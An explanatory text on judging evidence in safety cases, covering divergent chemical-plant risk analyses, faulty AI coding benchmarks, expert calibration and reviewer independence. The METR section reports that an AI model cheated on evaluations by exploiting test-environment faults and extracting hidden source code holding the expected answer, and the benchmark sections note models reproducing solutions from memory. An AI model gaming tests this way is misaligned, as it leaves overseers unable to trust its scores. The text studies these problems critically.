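A timing test can be run again, but much of the evidence in a safety case is analysis, such as an estimate of how often a pipe will burst and how many people the gas would reach. The European Union funded a project called ASSURANCE, which ran from 1998 to 2001, to find out how much such estimates depend on who makes them. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant. The participants included consultancies, research institutes, a university and a British government safety regulator.

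The teams received the same plant documents, visited the site once and shared the answers to their questions. Each then looked for hazards in its own way. The lists differed a good deal in detail, but every team found the most important hazards. The teams then analysed the accidents they had chosen and a common set of eleven, using their usual methods and data. Six teams calculated how often each accident would happen, while one counted how many independent failures it would take to cause each accident.

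The six sets of frequencies differed widely. For a break in the arm that unloads ammonia from trucks, the highest estimate was about once in 270 years and the lowest about once in 6.7 million years. Some of the differences had mundane causes. For one pipeline, one team considered ten metres of pipe and another a full kilometre. Only some teams allowed for the hours when a pipe was out of use. Teams also took failure rates from different databases, or different figures from the same one.

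The coordinators then fixed the pipe lengths, the hours of use and the number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated their estimates. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest for five of the accidents, before and after this change.

| Accident | Teams' own assumptions | Common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe ruptures | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank ruptures | 6,800 | 44 |
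| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank ruptures catastrophically | 150 | 3,100 |

The pipe estimates moved much closer together, so most of that disagreement had come from different descriptions of the plant. The estimates for the truck's unloading arm did not, because one team had included accidental movement of the truck and two kinds of faulty connection. No general failure data existed for these, and the team's guesses about them outweighed everything else in its estimate. Lauridsen and colleagues treat the arm as the one exception to a general narrowing of the differences to one or two orders of magnitude, but in their own figures the estimates for the truck's tank also ended up further apart than they had started.

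Estimates of the consequences varied too. The teams calculated the distance from a ruptured pressurised tank at which the gas would still kill one person in a hundred, and their answers ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. For the refrigerated tank, the teams disagreed about what "catastrophic rupture" meant. Some assumed that the whole contents escaped at once, others that the outer concrete wall held the liquid, and one that 40 per cent of the roof had broken.

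These differences would matter to a planner deciding where to allow houses. One team estimated that a permanent resident would face a yearly risk of death of at least one in 100,000 within an average radius of 125 metres, while another team put that radius at 1,310 metres.

The teams agreed more closely on how the accidents ranked by likelihood. All six that calculated frequencies put the catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank at or near the bottom. A risk analysis may therefore be a reasonable way to decide what to fix first, but it is poor evidence that a plant meets a numerical limit. The ranking still depended on the method. The team that counted failures placed the truck's tank among the most likely accidents. It placed the ship's unloading arm among the least likely, although four of the other six teams thought it the most likely of all.

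The exercise probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the teams had little contact with the plant's staff, who could have told them how long the pipes were. But a regulator normally receives only one analysis, with no others to compare it to. Any of the seven analyses could have come with a statement that a qualified team had followed a recognised method. The usual error margins would not have revealed the problem either, since in an earlier European exercise on system reliability, which Lauridsen and colleagues cite, each team's margins were much narrower than the differences between teams. Backing for a risk analysis therefore has to include its assumptions, and preferably a calculation of how the result changes when the assumptions change.

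*Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) argues that there is too little evidence that quantitative risk assessment in general is fit for purpose. Defenders of quantitative risk assessment reply that a badly done assessment doesn't discredit a good one. The paper answers that this distinction is only useful if somebody can tell which kind a given assessment is, and it offers a scale for grading assessments, based on flaws that other writers and peer reviewers had found. The ammonia results partly support both sides. Agreeing on the length of a pipe removed most of one disagreement, but no checklist would have supplied the missing data on truck connections.

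### Benchmarks with faulty tests

AI developers face the same question about method when they cite a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, as evidence of what a model can do. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given a description of a fault and the unfixed code, and has to write the fix. The fix counts if it passes hidden tests from the project's own repair. OpenAI created the set in 2024 from an older benchmark. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept those that seemed fair.

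OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked whatever they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the problems. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required some specific detail of the original fix. One problem, for example, required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the description. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered work that the description left out. For example, programmers had fixed three faults at once, but the description mentioned only one.

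These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, and those are more likely to have unfair tests. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16 per cent of the 500. A model that solved all the fair problems and none of the flawed ones would therefore score about 84 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent, which left little room to measure progress.

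Scores could also be too high. Every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions from memory, because the projects are public and developers use such material for training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software release that had introduced it. A model might therefore fail a task because of a bad test or pass it from memory, and the total score doesn't show how often either happened.

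OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. Five human engineers also reviewed each suspicious task, and this review judged 249 broken. The engineers were more than twice as likely to object that the tests were too lax and let incomplete fixes pass. Neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks, so the estimate leaves out any faults the filter missed.

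*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, found 15 to 24 per cent of tasks unsolvable. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because a task with lax tests is broken but can still be solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

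### One model, three time horizons

Even when the tasks are sound, the result can depend on the scoring rule. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

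| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

Each rule for scoring attempts in which a model cheated has a drawback. Counting them as failures may underrate the model, because it might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a high time horizon.

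The confidence intervals don't resolve this, because each is calculated under a single scoring rule. The estimate of 71 hours lies well outside the interval of 5 to 40 hours, much as the risk analysts' error margins had failed to cover the differences between teams. METR had a fixed rule, which prevents an evaluator from choosing the answer it likes best, but a reader who saw only "11.3 hours" would not know how much the figure depended on that rule. METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. It instead based its judgement that the model was not far ahead of others on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend.

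### Reporting a method so that others can judge it

Outsiders could question METR's result because they could see the scoring rule. Many published evaluations give less detail. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for what developers should disclose when they test whether a model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives, depending for instance on whether people or a program grade the answers. They fall into six groups:

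- which threat the test is relevant to, what result would raise or remove concern, and an example question
- the number of questions, and who or what graded the answers and how
- the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, and the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing effort that the testers used to get the model's best performance
- the results, with the number of runs and the uncertainty
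- a comparison, normally with human experts
- the conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, and any notable disagreement about it

A safety engineer would put much of this into a backing argument. The model version identifies what was tested, as the checksum does in the alert software's run records. Elicitation affects whether the method can detect the problem, because a model that fails with a careless prompt may succeed with a better one. McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard measures the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation, so a developer could score well by perfectly describing a poor test.

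Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who helped write the standard, then applied it to reports published before it existed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. For most tests, two of the three researchers graded the report separately, then all three settled the differences. The companies had a chance to object. Of 23 criteria, eight were met in full by at least one report, another eight were met only in part, and seven were not met by any. No report gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of what result would have overturned the conclusion.

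The omissions could change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on a test of problem-solving in virology laboratories. It had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers later required the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. The easier version had hidden an improvement in the ability the test was meant to measure. OpenAI stated which version it had used, but did not explain how that choice might affect the results.

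Three reports from a few months in 2025 can't show how the industry reports now, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. They also accept that other people could grade some items differently. Developers may have good reasons for some gaps, since publishing an example question or a clever prompt might help an attacker. In such cases, the standard lets a developer show the details to an independent body, which then states publicly that it has seen them. This gives the public some outside confirmation, though they have to trust that body.

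Other proposals try to fill gaps in the documents that developers already publish. The best known of these documents is the model card, which summarises a model and its test results. *EvalCards* (2025) criticises the model card format because it doesn't require developers to link each ability they tested to the benchmark, prompts and scoring they used. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) goes further by covering unreported results. Developers would have to state whether they had tested earlier versions of the model without reporting it, whether the published scores came from the released version, and how they had dealt with the risk of selective reporting. A similar form for the collision-alert software would have had a place to report the three slow runs.

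## Showing that the people were competent

Claim B7 in the collision-alert argument is that the testers and the analyst were competent to do the work. A writer in a hurry will attach their CVs. A CV lists where someone studied and which jobs she has held, but it seldom shows whether she can do the task in question. The evidence in a safety case also depends on at least three kinds of competence:

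- Competence in the system's domain. Somebody has to know how the alert software shares out processor time and what a busy morning in the control room is like. Otherwise nobody will notice that the recorded traffic makes an easy test.
- Competence in the method. The analyst has to know how to time an alert to a hundredth of a second, and why an average can't show that every alert met a limit.
- Competence in judging arguments. A reader has to notice when a report is attached to the wrong claim, or when an excuse rests on one man's memory.

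One person rarely has all three. A controller with thirty years' service may never have designed a timing test, and a statistician who spots the misused average may not notice anything odd about the traffic. The writer therefore has to match each person to a task, because a general statement that the team was suitably qualified does not show what its members were qualified to do.

### What the standards accept as proof

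British health and safety regulations define a competent person as someone with "sufficient training and experience or knowledge and other qualities" for the job, which is nearly circular. Judgements of competence can nevertheless replace outside inspection. In the building trade, installers who belong to an approved scheme may certify their own work, and by one estimate they were certifying 85 per cent of notifiable building work by 2019. A 2012 government report found that most schemes worked well but some had not met all the conditions of their authorisation.

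IEC 61508 requires an organisation to have procedures to ensure that everyone with safety responsibilities is competent, and to document that competence. It accepts training, technical knowledge, experience and qualifications as proof, provided they are relevant to the person's duties. The requirements become stricter with greater possible consequences, higher integrity levels and more novel designs. The standard does not specify a degree or number of years of experience, so the organisation has to decide what is enough.

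The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, wrote guidance on managing competence with two professional bodies, the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) and BCS, the computing society. The guidance puts more weight on what people do at work than on certificates they earned years ago. Under it, the employer defines the competence each role needs, assesses staff against those criteria, and repeats the assessment because skills fade and jobs change.

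There are also competence schemes for assessors. Under European Union rules, a railway that plans a significant change needs an assessment body to examine how it has managed the risk. The body must be competent in risk analysis techniques, in the parts of the railway that the change affects, and in applying or auditing management systems. These requirements correspond fairly closely to competence in method, in the domain and in judging other people's work, although auditing a management system is not quite the same skill as finding a gap in an argument.

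Laboratories face the most direct test of competence. The laboratory that issued the calibration certificate for the test rig's clock works to the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. The standard requires a laboratory to set competence requirements for each job that affects its results, authorise individuals for specific tasks and monitor their work. The laboratory must also take part in proficiency tests or other comparisons where suitable ones exist. In these, several laboratories measure the same item, and an organiser compares their results with a reference value or with one another. Accreditation covers a stated list of tests or calibrations, so being accredited to calibrate clocks does not show that a laboratory can calibrate radar equipment.

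Unlike the other kinds of proof, proficiency tests compare a tester's answer with the correct one. A supervisor watching someone run a test can see whether they follow the procedure, but may not be able to tell whether the result is correct.

### Do credentials predict performance?

Expert panels offer a partial answer, because organisers choose the members for their credentials and some then measure how well the members perform. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for measuring this, called the classical model. Before estimating the unknown quantity, the experts answer questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. She should think the true value has a 5 per cent chance of being below the low figure, a 50 per cent chance of being below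 the middle one and a 95 per cent chance of being below the high one.

Most experts are poor at stating probabilities. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports much the same for 49 studies. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, a statistician would reject the stated probabilities of about three-quarters of the 530 experts in those studies.

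Credentials are therefore a poor guide to how well people judge their own uncertainty, but they may still be a good guide to other skills. A surgeon who gives ranges that are too narrow may operate very well. None of these studies measured whether qualified testers write more accurate test reports.

### Cooke's model, with an example

The formulas are in Cooke (2016), *Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment*. An expert's three figures divide the scale into four intervals. If her probabilities are right, the intervals should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true values in the long run, so p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Call the fractions that actually fall in them s₁ to s₄. For N questions, the mismatch is

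r = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose figures were right would get a mismatch of at least r by chance. For large N, it is calculated from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A higher score is better.

An expert could get a decent calibration score with ranges so wide that they are useless, so the model also scores information, which measures how far she has narrowed things down. In the simplest version, the analyst compares her answer with one that spreads belief evenly over the whole plausible range. If her four intervals take up fractions b₁ to b₄ of that range, then

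information = p₁ ln(p₁/b₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/b₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/b₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/b₄)

averaged over the questions. Her weight is

weight = calibration × information, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off

The analyst divides each expert's weight by the total and uses the resulting weights to average the experts' probability distributions. The cut-off is part of a mathematical condition under which experts get their best long-run score only by stating what they believe.

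Suppose that, for claim B6, the alert team has to estimate how much the control centre's extra screens will delay an alert. Ten other centres have measured this for their own screens, and the plausible range is 0 to 200 milliseconds. Three engineers who haven't seen the measurements make estimates. To keep the arithmetic short, each gives the same three figures for every centre. (The engineers and the measurements are invented.)

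| | Ruth | Tom | Ivan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three figures, in milliseconds | 40, 100, 160 | 80, 100, 120 | 90, 100, 110 |
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Mismatch r | 0.89 | 6.22 | 15.0 |
| Calibration | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Information | 0.23 | 1.15 | 1.76 |
| Calibration × information | 0.187 | 0.116 | 0.003 |
| Share of the weight, with a cut-off of 0.05 | 62% | 38% | 0% |

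Ivan is nearly eight times as informative as Ruth, but he expected his ranges to contain nine of the ten true values, and six fell outside them. Ruth's calibration score is more than 400 times his. Cooke designed the scores so that calibration outweighs informativeness. Calibration varies even more on real panels. In the 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's (Colson and Cooke, 2017, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*).

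The weighted combination gives a 90 per cent range of 42 to 158 milliseconds for the team's own centre. The alert is still within the limit when the upper figure is added to the longest measured delay of 1.8 seconds. Equal weights would have given 46 to 154 milliseconds, so the scoring barely changes the result for this panel. The weights would matter more if the engineers disagreed about the middle figure too.

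### Does the weighting work on new questions?

In 32 of the 33 studies, the performance-weighted combination scored better than equal weights on the questions used to set the weights. Reusing those questions gives performance weighting an advantage. A fair test would use the quantities the experts were consulted to estimate, but people consult experts because they can't observe those quantities. Researchers instead set the weights using some of the questions with known answers and test the combination on the rest.

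Early results were mixed. Clemen removed one question at a time in 14 studies and found that performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the work to 40.

Cooke objects that removing one question at a time is an unfair test of the weights, because whoever did badly on the removed question always gains influence over the prediction for it. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80 per cent chance of heads, another gives it 20 per cent, and the coin has come up heads and tails equally often. Both experts deserve the same weight, and their combined forecast is 50 per cent. If the researcher leaves out one tail, the remaining record favours the expert who leans towards heads. She now gets four times the other's weight, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail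 only a 32 per cent chance.

Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights on 80 per cent of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, and in 42 of the 49 that Cooke and colleagues later examined. The advantage came from narrower ranges. Calibration on the held-back questions was somewhat worse, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. Cooke devised the method and co-wrote both papers, so further tests by people with no stake in it would be welcome, and the data are public.

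Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were only noise. They shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel, a thousand times per study. If the differences were noise, the real panel's average calibration should exceed that of 95 per cent of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts are consistently better calibrated than others, at least across questions whose answers are known.

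Asking experts for ranges and combining them properly may improve estimates more than weighting the experts by performance. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200, and the average of the experts' middle estimates was 533. When the analysts combined the full distributions instead, the middle of the result was close to 200 with or without performance weights. Over all the studies, most of the gain came from using the ranges this way. The average of the experts' middle estimates was typically off by 1.46 times as much as the equally weighted distributions, and by 1.65 times as much as the performance-weighted ones.

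Experts' scores also depend heavily on which questions they are asked. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) analysed 6,761 forecasts and found that scores varied more between questions than between experts.

### When expert judgements of risk are valid

An engineer can eventually measure the delay from extra screens, but not the yearly chance of a collision caused by a late alert, or not in time to be useful. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, ask whether experts deserve special trust on questions like this. They note that "expert" can mean either a person with qualifications, experience and other signs of authority, or a person who makes unusually accurate forecasts. A safety case that relies on an expert's number needs someone who is an expert in both senses.

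An expert might forecast better than other people because she has information they lack, because she understands what causes what in her field, or because she is good at forecasting in general. Rae and Alexander doubt that private information helps with forecasting major accidents, because there are too few past cases and those may not resemble the new one. Experts who rely on past cases give narrower ranges than lay people but are no more accurate. A large forecasting competition provides some evidence for general forecasting skill, but its questions were about news, especially politics, and the winners may have done well because they knew a lot about politics.

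Rae and Alexander find it plausible that expert judgement deserves special standing because experts understand causes, but "only for well understood local causal mechanisms". Experts have the greatest advantage when a few physical laws from a single field govern the outcome, as in predicting how a given rate of carbon dioxide emissions will affect temperature. They have the least when it is unclear what the model should include, as in predicting how governments will respond. People also need practice with clear feedback, because experience without it does not build expertise.

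People who estimate the rates of rare failures lack feedback on their estimates. Rae and Alexander cite an argument that even the least demanding failure targets in IEC 61508 are too low for anyone to demonstrate. An engineer may have estimated such rates for twenty years without ever learning that she was wrong. Rae and Alexander say that her figure is in practice an endorsement of the design and the process behind it, even if she states it as a probability.

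This position has less evidence behind it than its tone suggests. It relies on a synthesis of other people's research, much of it from outside safety. Rae and Alexander mention a review of eight studies that compared experts with lay people, but none of the studies measured whose estimates were accurate, so they leave open whether experts are more accurate. In an experiment where the answers were known, insurance underwriters did only slightly better than lay people at estimating the kind of mortality figures that underwriters worked with every day.

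Cooke's method does not fully avoid the problem either. Bolger and Rowe argue that scores on questions with known answers mostly reflect skill in stating probabilities, and that there is no reason to assume this skill carries over to the real question. Cooke replies that the calibration score is meant to measure this skill, and that there is no reason to assume it won't carry over. The shuffling test supports Cooke a little, since it shows that the skill persists across questions in a field, but it can't show that someone who is well calibrated on network delays is also well calibrated on accident rates.

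When several experts are available, Rae and Alexander favour a simple average and find no evidence that neural networks or "fuzzy" algorithms do better. An average helps when the errors fall on both sides of the truth. If the true delay is 100 milliseconds and two engineers say 80 and 140, they are wrong by 30 on average, but their average of 110 is wrong by only 10. If they say 120 and 140, their average of 130 is wrong by 30, which is no improvement. Cooke's results suggest that weighting the experts can beat a simple average where good test questions exist. Without such questions, a writer has little reason to use anything more complex than a simple average.

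### Expert opinion as evidence

EUROCONTROL says that evidence should consist of proven facts, such as test or simulation results, wherever possible. A safety case may use expert opinion only when there is no such evidence, and it must then include backing evidence that the experts' credentials and the method used to obtain their opinions are adequate.

The second condition is easy to neglect, although the wording of a question can change the answer. If the organiser mentions that the supplier expects a delay of 50 milliseconds, the engineers will tend to start from 50 and adjust too little. A briefing with ten pages on the network and one paragraph on the display units will draw attention to the network. On a verbal scale, two people who both call a delay "unlikely" may have very different probabilities in mind. Rae and Alexander recommend asking for upper and lower bounds instead of starting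 with a best estimate, and letting experts look for the information they want.

Adequate backing for the estimate of the screens' effect would therefore include the exact question, the briefing material, each engineer's answer before any discussion, and the rule for combining the answers. It should also include evidence that these engineers are likely to be right. EUROCONTROL asks for credentials, but experts with credentials score poorly on calibration, so the table of ten known delays would be better support than more credentials.

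### When few people have a track record

IEC 61508 requires more competence for novel designs, but the newer a technology is, the fewer people have relevant experience. Those who know it best often work for the developer, so a safety case may have to rely on people who are less competent but more independent.

Frontier AI is an extreme case. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on the website normaltech.ai, argues that "probabilities carry no authority by themselves". Forecasts of an AI catastrophe do look weak by Rae and Alexander's conditions, since people disagree about the mechanisms and the forecasters get no feedback. But much of the evidence about a new technology concerns smaller matters. An evaluator can predict how often a model will fail next week's tests and find out within the week how well she did. If she keeps score for a year, she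 has a track record of a sort. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) recommends small groups of forecasters selected for their performance, which supports choosing people in this way. However, success at predicting next week's tests is only weak evidence that someone can predict events ten years away.

Proficiency tests are another substitute for a long career. An organiser could send several test teams the same copy of the alert software, with a delay she has set, and see which teams measure the delay correctly. AI evaluators could examine a model deliberately trained to hide an ability. Such a test can show who is right only if the answer is already known. When seven teams analysed the ammonia plant, their disagreement proved that most of them were wrong about some of the frequencies, but not which teams were wrong.

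A mixed team can supply the three kinds of competence when no individual has them all. For the alert software, the team might consist of a controller, a timing specialist and someone who has reviewed many safety cases. Drawing on forecasting research, Rae and Alexander advise that members of such groups should share information as well as estimates, hear minority views and have a chance to revise their own. A team is less useful if everyone learned the subject from the same few papers, as can easily happen in a young field, because its members will tend to err in the same direction.

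Judging arguments is probably the easiest of the three to test without a track record. An organiser can take a finished safety case, plant some faults in it and count how many a candidate finds. For example, the organiser might attach the timing report to the wrong claim, delete the three slow runs or replace the calibration certificate with an expired one. A candidate who misses all of these should not review the real case, regardless of qualifications or experience. A good result is harder to interpret, because the exercise can only contain faults that the organiser knows how to plant, and the dangerous faults in a new technology may be of a kind nobody has seen before.

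## Showing that the reviewers were independent

A reviewer who finds every planted fault in a practice safety case may still approve a flawed timing report in a real one. She may notice that the test rig's log contains 63 runs and the report only 60, but accept the explanation about the network because her firm reviews most of this developer's products and wants to keep doing so. Another reviewer, with no stake in the result, may approve the report in good faith because she trained in the same department as the testers and, like them, assumes that the delay ends when the software sends the alert.

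Independence should guard against both pressure, where the reviewer gains from a favourable result, and shared blind spots, where she makes the same mistakes as the producer. These problems need different remedies. If somebody else paid the reviewer, she might report the missing runs, but she would still stop the clock too early. A reviewer from a rival company would have no wish to please the developer, but he would measure delays in the same way if the whole industry does. Investigators of the Nimrod, Boeing 737 MAX and Grenfell Tower disasters all criticised reviewers for being too close to the people they were checking.

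### Dimensions and grades

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) publishes a standard, numbered 1012, on checking that a product meets its requirements and its users' needs. The edition from IEEE (2005) divides independence into three dimensions, each of which an organisation may have to a greater or lesser extent. (The current edition, from IEEE (2025), covers hardware and whole systems as well as software.)

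- Technical independence: the reviewers took no part in developing the software, and they work out for themselves what the problem is and how the system solves it. They also use their own test and analysis tools. They may share a tool that would cost too much to duplicate, such as a large simulation, but must test it for errors that could hide errors in the software.
- Managerial independence: a separate organisation runs the review and decides what to examine, how and when. It sends its findings to the developers and the programme's managers at the same time, without asking the developers' permission.
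- Financial independence: somebody outside the development organisation controls the review budget, so the developers can't stop an awkward analysis by moving the money elsewhere.

Managerial and financial independence protect reviewers from pressure, while technical independence mainly helps them avoid sharing the developers' blind spots. The rule about tools matters for the alert software because a reviewer who repeats the timing tests on the developer's rig will use the same faulty clock. Money can weaken a review even when nobody is dishonest. A text from National Academies Press warns that tight deadlines and budgets can lead managers to cut independent checks just when a large software change requires more of them.

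Other standards set grades of independence according to risk. IEC 61508 does so for the people who assess whether a system is safe enough. ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, has four grades for those who check safety work, and sorts hazards into classes from A to D, with D the most serious. DO-178C instead lists objectives and marks some of them as requiring independence. It has 71 objectives for the most critical software (Rushby, 2015, *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*).

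| Standard | Dimensions or grades | How much independence, and when |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 1012 | Technical, managerial, financial | In the fullest ("classical") form, a separate organisation has all three |
| IEC 61508 | Independent person, department or organisation | Level 1: person. Level 2: person or department. Level 3: department or organisation. Level 4: organisation |
| ISO 26262 | I0: check recommended, by a different person. I1: check required, by a different person. I2: by someone from another team with a different direct superior. I3: by someone independent of the department in management, resources and authority to release the product | For the overall safety assessment, class B: I0. Class C: I2. Class D: I3 |
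| DO-178C | Each objective either requires independence or does not | Level A: 30 of 71 objectives. Level B: 18 of 69. Level C: 5 of 62. Level D: 2 of 26 |

Most of these grades measure organisational separation between reviewer and developer. Under DO-178C, a check is independent if somebody other than the author carries it out, or if a tool does the equivalent work, so a close colleague of the author may qualify. An independent organisation under IEC 61508 may still be paid by the developer. IEEE's technical dimension comes closest to assessing whether the reviewers think differently from the producers, but people who took no part in a project may still have learned from the same textbooks as those who did. A writer who cites a grade should therefore also state who pays the reviewer, who can dismiss her, which tools she shares with the developer and where she learned the subject.

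### The auditors of Gujarat

An auditor from a separate company would count as independent on most of these scales. Such auditors measured factory pollution in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and many of their reports were false. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's regulator to test whether different incentives would make the reports more accurate.

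Since 1996, the state had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. The rules included strong safeguards. Every audit team needed four members with relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. But most of the factories were textile plants, where a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees, and factories paid only about 24,000 for an audit, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

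The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and the factories had to accept them.
- A central fund paid each auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings. The auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced. The colleges could not themselves become auditors of these factories.
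- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the rest 40,000 or 35,000.

The other 240 factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of them, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

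Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks showed that 59 per cent exceeded it. The false figures tended to fall just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. The table shows the share of particle readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
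| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some firms worked under both systems at once, with the same degrees and certificates, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a factory under the new system. Differences in auditors' competence therefore do not explain the change.

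About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases just above it. The average reduction also depends on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

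The experiment can't show which of the four parts caused the improvement, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Two comparisons offer hints, though neither was randomised. The pollution that auditors reported rose sharply when accuracy pay began, and auditors who had recently had a back-check became more accurate even at factories under the old system. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the figures if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in business without random assignment. This is plausible, but the sample was too small to test it.

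Some parts of the package would transfer to safety cases more easily than others. Back-checks and accuracy pay both need a right answer to compare with. A regulator could rerun a fifth of the collision-alert timing tests without warning, but no instrument can check a reviewer's judgement that replaying recorded traffic is an adequate method. For such judgements, a regulator could still assign reviewers at random and pay them centrally, but the experiment doesn't show how well those two measures work without back-checks. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues mention that back-checkers might in time begin to collude with auditors.

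### Why a second reviewer catches less than expected

These incentives would not have helped an auditor who did not know she was making a mistake. The usual remedy for honest mistakes is a second reviewer. If two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of the defects in a safety case, and their errors are independent, both should miss only 4 per cent of them (20 per cent of 20 per cent).

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows why this is usually too optimistic. It examines how often programs fail together in N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. The same mathematics applies to reviewers.

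Take a single defect, and let θ be the proportion of qualified reviewers who would miss it. For a missing page, θ is close to 0. For a false assumption that nearly everyone in the field shares, it is close to 1. Now pick two reviewers at random and keep them apart. The chance that both miss this defect is θ × θ, or θ². Writing E for the average over all defects,

chance that one reviewer misses a defect = E[θ]

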